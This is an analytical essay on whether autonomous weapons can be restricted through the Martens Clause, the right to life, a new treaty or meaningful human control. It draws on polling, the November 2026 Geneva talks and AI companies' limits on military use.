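If autonomous weapons spread to dozens of states and armed groups, one army's scruples about dignity will not restrain the others, but a legal rule might. No treaty in force deals specifically with these weapons, so people who think machine killing wrongs its victims can try to bind states in three ways. They can argue that the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, already forbids it, argue that the human right to life does, or press for a new treaty.

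### The Martens Clause

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Friedrich Martens, a lawyer representing Russia, made it possible for them to sign the treaty by proposing a clause for cases it did not cover. In those cases, people would keep the protection of international custom, the "laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Later treaties repeat the clause, including the 1977 protocol that updated the Geneva Conventions. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) treats it as one of the places where the idea of dignity enters the laws of war.

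To show that the clause already outlaws autonomous weapons, a critic needs three premises:

1. Existing rules do not settle whether a machine may select and kill a combatant.
2. Such killing offends the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.
3. A weapon that offends them is unlawful for that reason alone.

The United States and Russia reject new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they think existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. The Martens Clause, part of that existing law, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", which depend partly on what the public thinks. Lawyers disagree most about the clause's legal force. Some read it as a reminder that custom still binds states where no treaty applies, and others as a guide to interpreting unclear rules. Only the most expansive reading makes it a source of prohibitions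 in its own right.

The International Court of Justice considered the Martens clause in 1996, in answering the UN General Assembly's question about whether nuclear weapons were legal. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant, and Britain argued that it could not ban a weapon without a customary rule to the same effect. The court held that the clause still applied and called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. An appeal to public conscience under the clause is therefore unlikely to make autonomous weapons unlawful, since they can be far less destructive than nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because the judges took account of states' decades of reliance on nuclear deterrence, and autonomous weapons have no such history.

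The clause can also be a reason to make new law, and the Holy See used it this way in a November 2026 paper. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* reports that the Holy See argued that conduct can violate the public conscience even if no rule expressly forbids it, and that obeying the laws of war is necessary but not sufficient. This argument doesn't need the third premise, but it leaves states free to disagree.

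### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. This rule is strict in peacetime, when police may kill only in exceptional cases and because of what the person is doing. A police drone that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would break the rule even if it never misidentified a rifle.

The right to life still applies in war, but as Perišić explains, lawyers use the laws of war to judge whether a killing is arbitrary. Those laws let the enemy kill an infantryman resting in a wood, so his right to life seems to give him no extra protection. A critic who thinks it does has to argue that a killing can be arbitrary because of how the decision was made, even if the victim was a lawful target. Asaro and Heyns believe this, but states have not accepted it as law.

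The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless their use conforms with the right to life. The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and an army could claim that a sufficiently accurate weapon meets the condition.

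Perišić points to another provision of the 1977 protocol, which requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break any rule of international law that applies to them, including human rights law. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the United States has not joined the protocol. National constitutions can be more effective, as the 2006 German judgment on hijacked aircraft showed, but only within one country.

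### Leading with dignity

A treaty could avoid these disputes, since states can ban a weapon without agreeing on why it is wrong. Campaigners still have to choose which reason to emphasise, and the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer think they have chosen the wrong one.

Rosert and Sauer trace the mistake to earlier successful campaigns. The campaign against landmines presented them as weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it won a ban in 1997. Opponents of cluster munitions compared unexploded bomblets with mines and won their own ban in 2008. It was natural to describe autonomous weapons as indiscriminate too, but their software, unlike a landmine, might learn to recognise civilians. If campaigners persuade the world that these weapons are wrong because they hit civilians, an army whose software rarely does so can claim an exemption. The argument also makes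 half-measures easier to justify, such as permitting the weapons at sea or in a marked "kill box" with few civilians.

Rosert and Sauer respond to the complaint that dignity is vague by pointing out that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, yet the laws of war depend on them. This is a good reply, but armies and courts have spent decades working out what those terms mean in war and have done much less to work out what dignity means there. Critics also object that a dead soldier is dead whoever killed him. Rosert and Sauer reply, in part, that a society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if its killing burdens no one's conscience. That prediction could prove false, so their case depends on evidence somewhat more than they want it to.

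They also advise against relying on the Martens Clause, because that would start another legal dispute. They expect dignity to persuade people directly, because most people react to killer robots instinctively rather than on legal grounds.

### What people tell pollsters

The most relevant experiment gives that expectation little support. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed a large sample of Americans to see how far attitudes to autonomous weapons depended on worries that the weapons cause accidents, that nobody is responsible for what they do, and that killing by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. There was only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons.

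Opposition therefore seems to weaken when people believe the machine makes fewer errors. This supports Rosert and Sauer's fear that backing for a ban could fade as the technology improves, but it also casts doubt on their remedy, since many people may care more about errors than about dignity.

Ordinary polls show more consistent opposition to autonomous weapons. Ipsos surveyed people in many countries for Stop Killer Robots. Rosert and Sauer also cite a YouGov poll in Germany, an online survey by the Open Roboethics Initiative, and a poll that the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned.

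| Year | Pollster | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ipsos | About 19,000 adults in 28 countries | Using autonomous weapons in war | 61% opposed, 21% in favour |
| 2018 | Ipsos | About 19,000 adults in 26 countries | The same | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| 2018 | YouGov | Adults in Germany | Handing control of weapons in war to AI | 71% opposed |
| 2015 | Open Roboethics Initiative | About 1,000 volunteers in 54 countries | An international ban | 67% in favour of a ban |
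| 2013 | Carpenter | 1,000 Americans | Using completely autonomous weapons in war | 55% opposed |

Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones. It did not say how often machines or soldiers make mistakes, so respondents had to rely on their own assumptions. In 2018 it also asked opponents to pick their reasons from a list. Two-thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said they would be unaccountable. This is the best polling evidence that something like the dignity objection influences people's views. But people can easily tick a statement of principle when nothing is at stake, and the American experiment suggests that some of these opponents would reconsider if the machine were more accurate.

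In 2016 Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, showed in two survey experiments that public support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the situation. Americans became more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them to protect American troops. He concluded that claims about the public conscience should be modest. A defender of the Martens Clause could reply that conscience differs from opinion, and that people who want their own soldiers protected may still think the weapon wrong. That is reasonable, but anyone who argues this can no longer cite the 61 per cent as proof of what conscience dictates.

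A better test of the dignity objection would describe an attack in which no civilians are nearby and the result is the same whether a person or a machine picks the targets. Fear for bystanders could not then explain any remaining opposition.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats have looked for a standard that people can accept whether or not they find the dignity objection convincing. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Drawing on the group's work and on Asaro's, Perišić writes that such control requires a person to verify that the target is legitimate and to start the use of force. That person needs training, good information, a clear head and enough time to deliberate, and must answer for the result.

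Under the compromise, critics would accept weapons that search, track and steer by themselves, as long as a person really decides whether to kill. Armies would keep much of the technology but give up some of its speed, and some of its usefulness when jamming cuts the radio link.

But each side can interpret the standard in its own way. Suppose again that an officer sends a munition over a wood for an hour to attack anyone carrying a rifle. He is trained and well informed, has taken his time, and will answer for what happens. An army could call that meaningful control of the attack. A critic could reply that nobody verified that the infantryman was a legitimate target, or even knew he was there.

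Perišić finds merit in both the dignity-based case for a ban and the objections to it. She thinks meaningful human control is the right way to reconcile the two, but considers a single definition of it unlikely and expects standards to vary with the type of weapon and its use. In every case, she requires that somebody be identifiable as responsible, which she regards as the minimum for preserving the victim's dignity, and that a person be able to approve or reject a targeting decision, even when a machine has proposed the target.

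If the second requirement means that a person must approve each target, it amounts to a ban rather than a compromise, because the weapon would no longer be autonomous. It would rule out the munition over the wood and perhaps also the guns that defend ships. If it means only that somebody could have intervened, it is much weaker, because automation bias and time pressure can make a veto worthless. Making someone responsible does not solve the problem either, because a court could punish the officer after the infantryman's death even though no person had decided that the infantryman should die.

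Governments have since agreed on a looser formula. On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts in Geneva adopted a report that requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Before its adoption, the group's chair clarified that a weapon can fall outside the report's definition if the attackers themselves have identified a particular formation as the target, according to a United Nations transcript. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, it is covered. The munition over the wood would therefore count as autonomous.

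At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The formula also makes control a means of obeying the law, so it gives no reason to require a human decision when the machine would obey the law without one. People who accept the dignity objection want a human decision even then.

### What institutions and governments want

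The ICRC combines an argument about reliability with one about ethics. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and, separately, those that target people. In a working paper for the experts, the ICRC (2026) also proposed that the remaining weapons be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not against objects such as a house that soldiers are using. The ban on targeting people would protect infantrymen no matter how well the software worked. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that the ethical problem is "a moral red line that we cannot cross" and that better technology cannot fix it.

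The Holy See bases its position most openly on dignity. In 2024 its representative in Geneva asked states to keep references to dignity at the centre of the talks, as Vatican News reported. He distinguished choosing, which an algorithm can do, from deciding, which requires a person to weigh values and duties. Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in his first encyclical in May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his demand for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force. According to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the Vatican objects in its November paper that these weapons reduce victims to data. It asks for a treaty banning weapons that select people as targets, and for a moratorium until one exists. It also rejects nominal supervision and wants the people in charge to have a real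 opportunity to question a machine's recommendation and refuse to use force.

Counts of the states that want new rules vary because they measure different things. In May 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 130 that supported a binding instrument. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. In October 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was among the nine that abstained. It is hard to infer a state's reasons from a vote for negotiations, so even 163 votes are weak evidence of a shared belief about dignity.

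States gave mostly legal reasons in September. In the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*), Austria asked for legal clarity, and Mexico asked for clear prohibitions and the protection of victims. Panama and Cuba regretted that the experts' report no longer included ethical considerations.

Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States praised the agreed language on human judgement and wanted further work on how existing law applies. In November it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Both governments can accept that people have dignity and hold that the laws of war already protect it, so they can agree with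 the Holy See that humans should keep control but disagree about a ban.

### Geneva, November 2026

States met from 16 to 21 November to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia used this power to hold up the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over when observers, including campaign groups, could speak.

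The consensus rule had already shaped the experts' report. The August draft, on which the ICRC commented, would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Brazil said in September that the final report had dropped the language on predictability, reliability and traceability and weakened the prohibitions. Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations". RBC-Ukraine named the United States and Russia, and reported that they had removed a requirement for a person to check targets before a strike. If the objection about reliability also had so little success, the vagueness of dignity cannot be the only reason for the difficulties of the weapons' opponents.

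Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Guardian*, reported that they wanted a treaty within a year. Most states supported a binding agreement, but some would not accept even the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. According to A News, the experts may also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

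Reports disagree about the positions of some important states. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* includes France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, also relaying the *Guardian*, puts both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, and says China was open to a new protocol. France had said in September it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one everybody could support, so both descriptions of its position may be partly right.

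Supporters of a treaty could leave this forum, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did, and write a stronger text without the states that object. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states able to build the weapons stayed out. The landmine ban made mines disreputable even among some governments that never joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear Russia.

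The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That description leaves little room for a dignity objection to killings that the laws of war permit. But if states adopted the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, those who raise this objection would get most of what they want, even if the text never mentioned dignity.

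### Limits set by AI developers

Companies can refuse to supply software for autonomous weapons without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to make more use of AI and autonomy. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) reports that by February companies reluctant to help with autonomous weapons faced threats of a backlash.

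The best-known refusal came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that it would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons because current systems were "simply not reliable enough" and could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. But he wrote that such weapons might be critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. That offer is incompatible with the view that machine killing violates dignity.

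OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon days later, relied on existing rules. Its published contract language bars using its systems to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a person to choose each target, so this limit may still allow considerable autonomy in targeting. OpenAI said the agreement holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at the time, even if the policies later change. Anthropic's limit is stricter for now, but its stated reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.
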